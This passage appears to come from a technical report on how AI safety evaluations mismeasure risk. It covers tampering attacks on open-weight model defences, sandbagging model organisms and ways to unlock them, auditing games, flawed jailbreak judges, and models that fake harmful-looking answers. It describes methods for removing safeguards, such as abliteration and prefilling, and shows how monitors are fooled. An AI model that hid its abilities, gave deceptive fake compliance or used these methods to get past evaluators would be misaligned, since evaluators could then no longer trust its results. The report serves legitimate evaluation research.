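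Repeating the attack and keeping the best result deals with much of this. If a fine-tuning run breaks a defence 40 per cent of the time, one run misses the weakness in 60 per cent of evaluations, but five runs all miss it in only 8 per cent. Searching over attack settings also helps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried 40 configurations of each of nine tampering attacks on 21 models, including released versions with circuit breakers, TAR and latent adversarial training. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. After the worst attack, every model's harmfulness was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

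With enough searching, fine-tuning again finds the weaknesses that a fixed recipe misses. But it also makes all the models look vulnerable, as the retuned embedding-space attack did.

Fine-tuning may also be the wrong attack for testing these defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested models protected by TAR and by SEAM, a defence that makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. They used prefilling and "abliteration", which edits the weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusing. Neither requires further training, yet together they raised attack success rates from mostly below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. Kuo and colleagues point out that fine-tuning defences assume an attacker must teach the model something harmful, when the model often already contains enough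 harmful knowledge. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues for testing prompts and internal representations, not only fine-tuning. An evaluator who tested such a model only by fine-tuning it could badly underestimate the harm it can do.

### Models that never learned the material

Unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the relevant documents before training. They built a list of 6,178 terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques, and flagged any document containing at least two of them. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text. A weaker version had a classifier review some of the flagged documents first. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text.

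On a version of WMDP-Bio without the questions that models could guess from the answer options alone, the strongly filtered model scored 35.4 per cent and the unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent. When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered model scored 24.4 per cent and the unfiltered model 36.3 per cent. Filtering barely changed general knowledge. Both models are weak by current standards, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a frontier model.

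Filtering was a much stronger defence against fine-tuning than unlearning or circuit breakers. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of the relevant biology papers, far more than the unlearning methods had withstood. Circuit breakers on the unfiltered model soon failed, even when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and put the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, but circuit breakers made models fail even though the answer was in the prompt. The fine-tuning test and this "open-book" test therefore rank the two defences in opposite order. A low score after fine-tuning shows that the model has little knowledge to recover, but not how well it can use information that a user or a search tool supplies.

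Che and colleagues' rule concerns knowledge stored in the model, and the prompts in their study did not supply missing facts. A developer also needs an open-book test to predict the risk from a model that can search through many papers and combine what it finds, which is how people increasingly use AI systems. Such a test is less relevant to simple questions. Supplying the answer to one is not an attack, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool that finds dangerous information could read it without the model's help.

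Testing the two threats separately isn't enough either. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers resisted fine-tuning and open-book questions when each was used alone, but no defence withstood both threats at once.

Filtered models also differ from one another. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can learn without any particular facts. An evaluator therefore has to know what, if anything, a developer filtered out.

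Even for stored knowledge, the result of fine-tuning depends on more than what the model knows. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled the weights of two *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned the models on WMDP-Bio questions. One rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy after fine-tuning by 8.7 percentage points. Another lowered the unfiltered model's accuracy by 17.3 points, which an evaluator could have mistaken for resistance to tampering.

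A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) give the same product, so the two models behave identically. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second. The second model therefore learns about 32 times as fast from the same training example, and with larger steps it may overshoot and learn nothing useful. The two experiments used a single simple optimiser and a short attack, so a better-tuned attack might remove much of the difference.

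*DETER* (2026), which suppresses knowledge during pretraining, uses a fairer procedure. It tunes the attacker's learning rate and measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. This measure of the attacker's effort also avoids saturation.

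## Recovering hidden capabilities from models locked in different ways

A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may have it without showing it. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model scores below its real ability on an evaluation. An evaluator who suspects this tries to elicit the ability by changing the prompts, training the model further or altering its internal activations. If nothing raises the score, the evaluator usually concludes that the score is about right.

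That conclusion depends on how well the elicitation methods work, and researchers have no collection of naturally occurring sandbaggers to check them on. They therefore build model organisms, which are models with a deliberately added flaw, and check whether a test finds it. Here the score after elicitation is this report's proxy, and the model's true ability, which the builders know, is the target measure. It is not yet known whether a method that works on these models also works on a model that came to hide its abilities in some other way.

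### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced the most common kind of model organism for sandbagging. They trained a capable model on two sets of examples:

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Here x is a question, and the weak answers come from a much less capable model. After training, the locked model imitates the weak model unless the prompt contains the password. The builders can add the password to measure the locked model's real ability. The testers try to recover that ability without the password.

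Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password. Researchers now use fine-tuning as the baseline for new methods.

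Unlocking worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Answers from a weak 7-billion-parameter model restored only part of the ability, which matters if a model is hiding an ability that no human or trusted model can demonstrate. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password lock may be a simple rule, whereas naturally hidden abilities could depend on context in much more complicated ways.

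Later studies express success as the share of the gap recovered:

R = (a_elicited − a_locked) / (a_honest − a_locked),

where each a is an accuracy. If a model scores 5 per cent when locked, 85 per cent with the password and 81 per cent after elicitation, R is 76/80, or 95 per cent. A negative R means that the attempt made the score worse.

### Setting one coordinate to its honest value

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and requires correct answers to train on. Steering alters the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. On an earlier benchmark, the Elicitation Game, fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering by adding a fixed vector could not. In August 2026, Linh Le, Hong Kiat Tan and David Williams-King revisited this result in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*.

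They ran a locked model on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and recorded its activations at the last word fragment of each prompt. The difference between the two averages at a given layer, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. For any activation h, the product h·v is its coordinate along that direction. Reference-grafting changes this coordinate and nothing else:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

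The middle term removes the current coordinate, and the last term puts in t\*, the average coordinate when the model answers honestly.

In one locked model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (−20, −20), so that h·v is −28. Grafting adds 96 times v, or (57.6, 76.8), which gives (37.6, 56.8). The new coordinate is 68, and the part of the activation at right angles to v is unchanged.

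The researchers also tried values between −28 and 68. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate reached about 31, which is 61 per cent of the way from −28 to the honest value of 68, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero, a simpler edit, recovered only about a third of the gap in this model because zero is only 29 per cent of the way. Le and colleagues think adding a fixed vector failed in the Elicitation Game for a similar reason.

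They grafted at up to five layers per model, choosing the layers that brought the model's answers closest to its honest ones. They repeated the test on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | Lowest recovery among the eleven models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% | 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% | 103% |
| Setting the coordinate to zero | 6% | 101% |
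| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% | 3% |

These results are very consistent, but all eleven models had the same kind of lock, and grafting worked less well outside this group. Among the models released with the Elicitation Game, grafting recovered 99 and 94 per cent for two Mistral models but 44 per cent for a Gemma model. When the locked ability was programming, it recovered at least 92 per cent for three models specialised in code but 39 per cent for a general-purpose model.

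The method also needs examples of honest behaviour, which the researchers obtained by using the password. Two to five pairs were enough, but a real evaluator would not have the password. When the researchers estimated the direction without it, on a model locked on two subjects, recovery fell to about 28 per cent. The high figures therefore show that a small edit can undo this kind of lock, but not that an evaluator could find that edit without the password.

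### Adding circuit breakers to the lock

Le and colleagues then added circuit breakers to a password lock, so that the rerouting took effect whenever the password was missing. Grafting recovered −11 per cent of the gap, compared with 99 per cent on the same lock without circuit breakers. No method they tried on this model, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 per cent.

The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within four percentage points of the original model's. Removing the weights added by the circuit-breaker training restored the ordinary lock. An evaluator who had validated grafting and fine-tuning on eleven models, with near-perfect results, would have tried both on this model and concluded that it had no hidden ability.

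Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) offer an explanation in a companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They propose that in an ordinary lock, early layers set the coordinate to its sandbagging value and a later layer uses it to determine the answer. Correcting the coordinate between those two points restores the honest answer. Correcting it earlier allows another layer to change it back, and correcting it later is useless because the answer is already determined.

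In tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, grafting at a single layer worked in 28 of 33 runs on models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but in none of 15 runs on circuit-broken models. Circuit-breaker training makes every layer in a wide middle band alter the whole activation, including the part that carries the answer, so correcting one number is not enough at any layer.

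A second technique did unlock the circuit-broken models. Tan and colleagues stored the intermediate results that the model's attention layers compute from the password, then inserted them while the model answered a prompt without it. This recovered 100 per cent of the gap, but they also proved that it is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so it doesn't help an evaluator who lacks the password. Stored results from a wrong password in the same format worked about as well, and by the same proof, typing that wrong password in the prompt would have worked too. These locks evidently responded to the password's format, which makes them easier to open by guessing than their builders intended.

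Fine-tuning does work on some circuit-broken models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tried several methods on Mistral models from the Elicitation Game. The table gives accuracy in per cent, not the share of the gap recovered. "Base" and "instruct" are the versions of Mistral before and after training as an assistant.

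| Method | Base, password lock | Base, circuit breakers added | Instruct, password lock | Instruct, circuit breakers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the answer | 57.0 | 60.8 | 50.3 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 26.8 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 55.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning every weight | 28.2 | 58.4 | 17.8 | 29.4 |
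| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 57.1 | 51.6 | 39.2 |

Both kinds of fine-tuning did better on the circuit-broken models than on the plain locks, the reverse of what Le and colleagues found. Results on one kind of lock were also a poor guide to results on the other. On the base model, solved examples were the best method against the plain lock but the second-worst once circuit breakers were added. Across the six methods, the Spearman correlation between results on the two kinds of lock is about 0.26 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruct model, though with so few methods neither can be distinguished from zero.

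### When a multiple-choice score misleads

Le and colleagues also tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released with the Elicitation Game. Grafting appeared to recover 89 per cent of the gap in a multiple-choice test that compared the probabilities of the answer letters. But when the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, scoring 0.45 for coherence compared with about 1 when the model had the password. Once they required coherent text, recovery fell to 35 per cent.

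On the released models with plain password locks, grafting restored both correct answers and coherent writing. The multiple-choice score was therefore a good proxy for usable ability on those models, but not on the circuit-broken model, which could often pick the right letter even though it couldn't write coherently. A developer could check this scoring method on any number of models with plain password locks without seeing the problem.

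Which figure matters depends on the question. If the evaluator wants to know whether hazardous knowledge is still in the weights, 89 per cent is strong evidence that it is. Someone who wants long written instructions from the model would get much less from grafting, closer to the 35 per cent figure.

The scoring method can't explain everything. Le and colleagues say that the released model confirms their result, but grafting recovered −11 per cent on the circuit-broken model they built and 89 per cent on the released one, apparently on the same kind of multiple-choice score. Even the stricter 35 per cent is well above −11. The two models may differ enough in the strength of the rerouting, or in the layers it affects, that "circuit-broken" is too broad a category for predicting what will work. Such differences could also be why Niyigaba and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. They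 report accuracy without a separate measure of coherence, so some of what fine-tuning recovered may not be usable ability either.

### Directions that carry over to new subjects but not to new locks

A direction fitted on one subject usually works on others. Le and colleagues used a direction fitted on school science questions to recover withheld answers about hazardous biology, and the reverse also worked. Across four sets of questions and four sizes of Qwen model, average recovery was 91 to 98 per cent when they fitted and tested on different subjects, and 87 to 99 per cent when they used the same subject. The direction seems to reflect that the model is withholding an answer, regardless of subject.

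The direction depends heavily on how the researchers induced the sandbagging, although an evaluator could reasonably take the preceding result as evidence of a general signal. The researchers compared directions by the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions. It was 0.06 to 0.13 between prompted and fine-tuned sandbagging, and 0.17 to 0.26 between sandbagging from reinforcement learning and from fine-tuning. Two random directions scored about 0.03, so these directions are a little more closely related than chance, but a cosine of 0.26 still corresponds to an angle of 75 degrees.

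Grafting recovered 96 to 104 per cent of the gap when the direction came from the same type of sandbagging, whether prompted or fine-tuned. A direction taken from prompted sandbagging recovered almost none of the gap in fine-tuned sandbagging, and one taken from fine-tuned sandbagging recovered a small and variable amount in prompted sandbagging.

The same coordinate can serve as a detector, since its value differs between honest and sandbagged answers. Le and colleagues measured the detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sandbagged answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector fitted on school science scored close to 1.0 on questions about hazardous subjects. Across ways of inducing sandbagging, the average AUROC was 0.42, with individual runs ranging from 0.0 to 1.0.

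That range matters more than the average. An AUROC of 0.0 means that the detector separated the answers perfectly but reversed the labels, marking every honest answer as sandbagged. A detector may therefore separate the answers of a new kind of model clearly and still be completely wrong, and the evaluator couldn't tell without some answers already known to be honest.

Transfer was imperfect even when the locking method stayed the same. In the experiments on new subjects, the researchers tested each direction on the model it was fitted on. When they applied a direction from one password-locked model to another that was trained separately, it recovered only 48 to 76 per cent of the gap. Fitting the direction on the suspect model would avoid this loss, but the evaluator would then need examples of that model answering honestly.

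### Auditing models without knowing which ones sandbag

In all of these experiments, the testers knew that the model was hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the test more realistic by withholding that information. A red team of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, and a separate blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tasks.

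Two of the models were sandbaggers. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tasks unless it received a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces instead of two. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

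The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them, and classified only one correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was not benign. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, including Cedar. Guessing by coin toss would get one or none right about 19 per cent of the time, so the first result doesn't show that the team's methods were worse than guessing. It does show that a capable team could spend a month of working time on the models and still approve the wrong one.

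The blue team had done much better in a trial game with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbaggers just by reading transcripts, and it made no false accusations. One reason is that the red team had made a trial sandbagger by prompting a model to underperform and training it on the results, so it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes, whereas Cedar had learned to imitate a real weaker model and its mistakes looked unintentional. The same detection method therefore did well on one kind of model organism and failed on another, though both met the same definition of sandbagging.

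Adding noise to the weights after the game gave a similar result. Noise can disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability, so a rise in score may be a warning sign. Taylor and colleagues had seen the best score roughly double on models prompted to sandbag. On the tasks where Cedar and Oak underperformed, the best score rose by an average of 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent on tasks where models performed well. Training models not to refuse requests had elicited hidden abilities in some earlier studies, but it raised none of these models' scores and lowered many.

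Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task was the most successful method. It removed the sandbagging from both models, although the team ran out of time during the game and tried it on Oak's hacking exercises only afterwards. It was less reliable for detection, because it also improved the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging. One benign model gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test. The gain was also a poor estimate of how much sandbagging had lowered a model's score. On the hacking exercises, Oak gained about 35 points from a demonstration but only 13 from its password.

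For Oak, the demonstration also had to come from the right task, since training it on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. Cedar sandbagged on nearly everything, so training it on a single science transcript raised its hacking score by 17 points. An evaluator who tested for hidden abilities on a safe task, and hoped the result covered a dangerous one, would have detected Cedar's sandbagging but not Oak's.

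Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from real sandbaggers. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of a goal might resist elicitation, for instance by performing well only when it detected that it was being trained. They add that such a model might be easier to catch if it had to reason about its strategy in writing, which locked models don't need to do. Both of their sandbaggers came from the same Llama model, and nobody has yet found enough natural cases of sandbagging to compare.

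In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how easy the usual locks are to undo. They argue that a useful model organism must still have the hidden ability, and that the ability must be hard to elicit. We learn little about a method when it recovers an ability that almost any method would recover, and nothing when it fails to recover one the model has lost. The team tested models that looked for security flaws in code but didn't report those a weaker reviewer would probably miss.

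When simply asked, a password-locked model reported 0.7 per cent of these hard flaws. After 64 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary chat unrelated to code, it reported 31 per cent. An unlocked version reported 71 per cent before the same training and 32 per cent after it, so the training damaged the ability but removed the lock almost entirely.

Finke and colleagues then built a model to withstand such methods. After the same 64 steps, it reported only 3 per cent of the hard flaws, and an evaluator who stopped there could easily have concluded that it could not find them. After 512 steps, it reported 40 per cent.

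## Automated judges applied to models they were not validated on

An attack success rate depends on a judge, which is itself a proxy for a person who would read each answer and decide whether it is harmful. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers, and they tend to report high agreement. But those answers came from particular models. If a new kind of training changes what answers look like, the judge may make mistakes that did not show up in validation. A proxy that perfectly predicts the attack success rate will then also predict the judge's mistakes.

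### How a judge's errors change the result

Suppose a careful reader would call a share p of a model's answers harmful. The judge flags a share r of those answers (its recall) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The reported attack success rate is then pr + (1 − p)f. The judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, is pr divided by that sum. The table shows an invented judge with a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent. These rates would look excellent in most validation studies.

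| Answers that are really harmful | Reported rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 98% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 5% |

The judge has the same error rates in every row, but its precision falls sharply as the models get safer. The two safest models differ tenfold in how often they give harmful answers, yet the judge flags 2.9 per cent of answers from one and 2.1 per cent from the other. An evaluator who had validated this judge on easily broken models would have good reason to trust it, but two-thirds of the answers it flagged on a robust model would be harmless.

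The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same from one model to the next. There is now some evidence that they don't.

### Human labels for 6,642 flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the kinds of answers attacks produce. Its corresponding author, Leo Schwinn, had earlier retuned the embedding-space attack on circuit breakers. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B). The five attacks were GCG, Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG, PAIR, best-of-N, and plain prompting with repeated sampling. People then rated the answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

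The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. One passage gives the total as 6,442, which is evidently a slip. The paper also reports 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones but swaps their percentages, giving 78 per cent as harmful and 22 per cent as harmless. It says elsewhere that higher harm ratings were rarer, so the counts are probably right and people rated about 22 per cent of the answers as harmful.

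This figure is low for answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail, so the researchers labelled only flagged answers to avoid using up the budget on obvious refusals.

They then gave four other judges 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On answers to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45 per cent of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent for the larger Gemma. Each pairing of attack and model had about 137 answers, so this 13-point gap is only just larger than sampling error would explain, and the researchers picked the example from a large grid of results. The study is therefore better evidence that the judges did badly overall than that any particular pairing is especially hard.

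A judge with a badly chosen threshold might still rank answers correctly. The researchers checked this with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a harmful answer above a harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it reliable.

The 0.48 was for Geisler and colleagues' attack. The attack searches for high judge scores, so it can succeed by finding answers that the judge scores too highly. Judge error may therefore account for part of the rise from 2 to 23 per cent that they reported against circuit breakers. It is less likely to explain the 100 per cent that Nasr and colleagues reported, because they checked their results by hand.

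### What near-chance accuracy does and does not mean

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports near-chance accuracy on answers that one judge had already classified as harmful. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100 look harmful. A judge that is right about 99 per cent of the refusals and 55 per cent of the answers that look harmful is right 94.6 per cent of the time overall. Its developers could truthfully report high agreement with people, even though it does little better than chance on the answers that look harmful.

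The hard cases still matter more than their number suggests. Most evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags at least one answer to a request, so the attack success rate counts only flagged answers. But we can't tell from the study how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed. Selecting answers that one judge got wrong may also have made the other four seem less accurate, if all five tend to make the same mistakes.

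They do seem to be. The researchers measured agreement among n judges with the score

S = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the share of judges that call an answer harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they all agree, about 0.19 if they split three to one, and 0 if they split evenly. On several requests the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. When the other three judges were all wrong about an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 per cent. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed near its overall level of a little over 50 per cent.

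Some of those unanimous errors may be mistakes by the human labellers. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the verdicts, so labelling mistakes at that rate are unlikely to explain so large a drop. A common precaution, which Beyer and colleagues also took in their study of 33 models, is to count an answer as harmful only if two judges flag it. This removes the mistakes that one judge makes alone, but not those that both make.

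The researchers also offer a subset of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70 per cent accuracy, up from 57 or 53 per cent on all 100 (the paper gives both figures). They chose the 41 using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new answers would probably be lower. The subset is also known to be easy to judge only for the four models in the study.

### Correcting for precision

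*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported attack success rate by the judge's precision, which an evaluator can estimate by having people label a sample of the answers it flagged. In this invented example, the correction reverses the ranking of two attacks on the same model.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with a flagged answer, out of 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 40% |
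| Precision in a labelled sample | 40% | 75% |
| Corrected success rate | 24% | 30% |

The same thing happened in one of the study's comparisons. Of the attacks shown, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. It generates so many answers that the judge is likely to misclassify some as harmful, even if none are.

The correction removes false alarms but does not account for harmful answers the judge missed. In the notation above, it turns the reported rate into pr. To get p, the evaluator must also divide by recall, which requires labeling a sample of the answers the judge did not flag.

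It also treats each request as if it had only one flagged answer. If a judge's precision is 30 per cent, five answers to a request are flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is really harmful is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. In practice the chance will often be lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one answer to a request may well wrongly flag similar ones.

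Precision depends on the combination of judge, attack and model. An evaluator who estimates precision on existing models and applies the estimate to a new one assumes that the judge's errors carry over, which is the assumption the correction was supposed to avoid.

### Circuit breakers and garbled answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test circuit breakers or any other special defence. The researchers list this as a limitation and say the incoherent text that circuit breakers cause may make judging even worse.

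*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports the HarmBench judge's false positive rate for each model, based on human review of answers the judge had counted as successful jailbreaks. From the context, this rate seems to be the share of flagged answers that the reviewers rejected (1 minus precision), not the f defined above. It was 6 per cent for Llama 3 8B and between 1 and 5 per cent for six commercial models, but 43 per cent for the model with circuit breakers and 38 per cent for Cygnet, the more elaborate version.

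Suppose an evaluator measured the judge's precision as 94 per cent on ordinary Llama 3 and used that figure to correct a reported rate of 50 per cent on the circuit-breaker model. The corrected rate would be 47 per cent. With the circuit-breaker model's own precision of 57 per cent, it would be 28.5 per cent.

These figures don't show that garbled text was the cause. Precision also falls when harmful answers are rarer, as in the first table, and circuit breakers make them rarer. Adding a system prompt (a standing instruction before the user's message) brought Cygnet's figure down to 20 per cent, so the error rate depended on more than the model's weights. The error made these defences look weaker than they were, whatever its cause.

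A keyword judge, which only looks for signs of refusal, can count garbled text as a successful jailbreak. The one Helm and colleagues used in their study of jailbreak susceptibility counts an answer as a success if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. If a model with circuit breakers starts to comply and then writes gibberish, its answer meets both conditions.

Suppose an attack gets past an ordinary model's refusals on 60 of 100 requests and produces a harmful answer each time. With a circuit-breaker model, the attack gets past refusals on the same 60 requests, but 57 of the answers turn into nonsense before providing anything useful. A human reader would put the attack success rates at 60 and 3 per cent. The keyword judge would put both at 60 per cent, so the defence would appear to have done nothing.

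The keyword judge was a reasonable choice for the models that Helm and colleagues studied. Across 79 models, its attack success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with those of a language-model judge, which read the answers to a sample of 493 prompts. But these were models that companies offer through a commercial service, and most of them presumably either refuse or answer in fluent prose. A judge that looks only for refusals works when nearly every other answer complies. The comparison also included no human labels.

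Keyword judges are still in use. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) includes one that treats an answer as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase or is shorter than 50 characters. The researchers say they did not validate the 50-character limit and the judge has known defects, so they report its results only for comparison. Their main judge is a language model that can label an answer "confused" if the tested model failed to understand the request and gave no harmful content. That label might catch gibberish, but they have not yet checked this judge against human labels either.

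### Answers that sound harmful but are false

A judge that reads for meaning can recognise gibberish but has more trouble with a fluent answer that contains deliberate mistakes. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models pretend to comply with harmful requests by giving answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong or otherwise useless.

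*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that answers that only appear harmful fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the researchers tried. More capable models were better at faking such answers. Models' willingness to fake them varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and the researchers found no apparent cause. An evaluator therefore can't use a predecessor's behavior, or what is known about a model's training, to infer whether apparently successful jailbreaks of that model are real.

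The experiments show what judges would miss if a model faked its answers, but they don't measure how often models do so. Panfilov and colleagues brought out the preference with a prompt that set out the choice between refusing, complying and faking, which a model doesn't get in an ordinary evaluation. They tested the judges on answers that they had told models to fake.

Human labels would not necessarily solve the problem, because most people can't tell whether a chemical procedure would work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions were correct, so they could have marked a convincing fake as harmful. A judge could match those labels perfectly and still greatly overestimate the practical help an attacker would get. Whether that is an error depends on what the attack success rate is meant to measure. A developer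 should count the fakes as failures when measuring how often refusal training fails, but not when measuring how much danger the model adds.

Panfilov and colleagues reliably detected the fakes with linear probes on the models' internal activations, and checked the probes on tasks where the right answer was known. The method is promising for developers, who have access to the activations. But they would need to validate a probe on each new kind of model, because the directions for detecting sandbagging induced in one way worked poorly when it was induced in another.

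Developers can also train a model to fail in this way. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote misleading or nonsensical answers to harmful requests and trained models to prefer these to real harmful answers if the safeguards failed. In one example, the model agrees to explain how to write hate mail, then recommends invisible stamps and whispering to a paper aeroplane. Four automated judges classified the answer as harmful, but a human reader did not.

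*Training with Honeypots* describes the attack success rate as a proxy for real-world harm, and its results show that the two can diverge. On Qwen3 8B, the training reduced the ordinary attack success rate only slightly. It also reduced the rate of attacks that produced usable instructions, and human annotators found the answers less actionable and often nonsensical. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary rate would miss much of the benefit. The researchers have released 5,000 decoy answers, most of which current judges wrongly flag, and other developers can use them to test judges or train models.

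### From refusals to safe completions

Developers sometimes change what they count as a good answer to a harmful request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, August 2025) describes such a change at OpenAI. The company had trained earlier models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Its o3 model refused a suspiciously worded question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but gave full technical details when the same question was worded neutrally.

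Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. On restricted subjects it gives a "safe completion", which is general guidance without the details someone would need to cause harm. When even that would be unsafe, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one model scores each answer's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

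reward = h × s.

Suppose a flat refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, a cautious overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 and 0. Their rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0, so training discourages both flat refusals and dangerous answers.

Counting refusals is a fair proxy for safety in a model trained to refuse, because an answer that isn't a refusal is usually a failure. This invented example shows what happens to the proxy when the training changes.

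| Answers to 100 harmful requests | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 50 |
| Safe partial answers | 0 | 42 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 8 |
| Attack success rate from counting refusals | 10% | 50% |
| Attack success rate from an accurate judge | 10% | 8% |

The second model is slightly safer, but the refusal count makes it look five times as vulnerable. Keyword judges can also overcount refusals. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5 opens its answer to the pyrotechnics question with an apology and a refusal, then offers a page of general help. A keyword judge would record a refusal whatever came after the apology.

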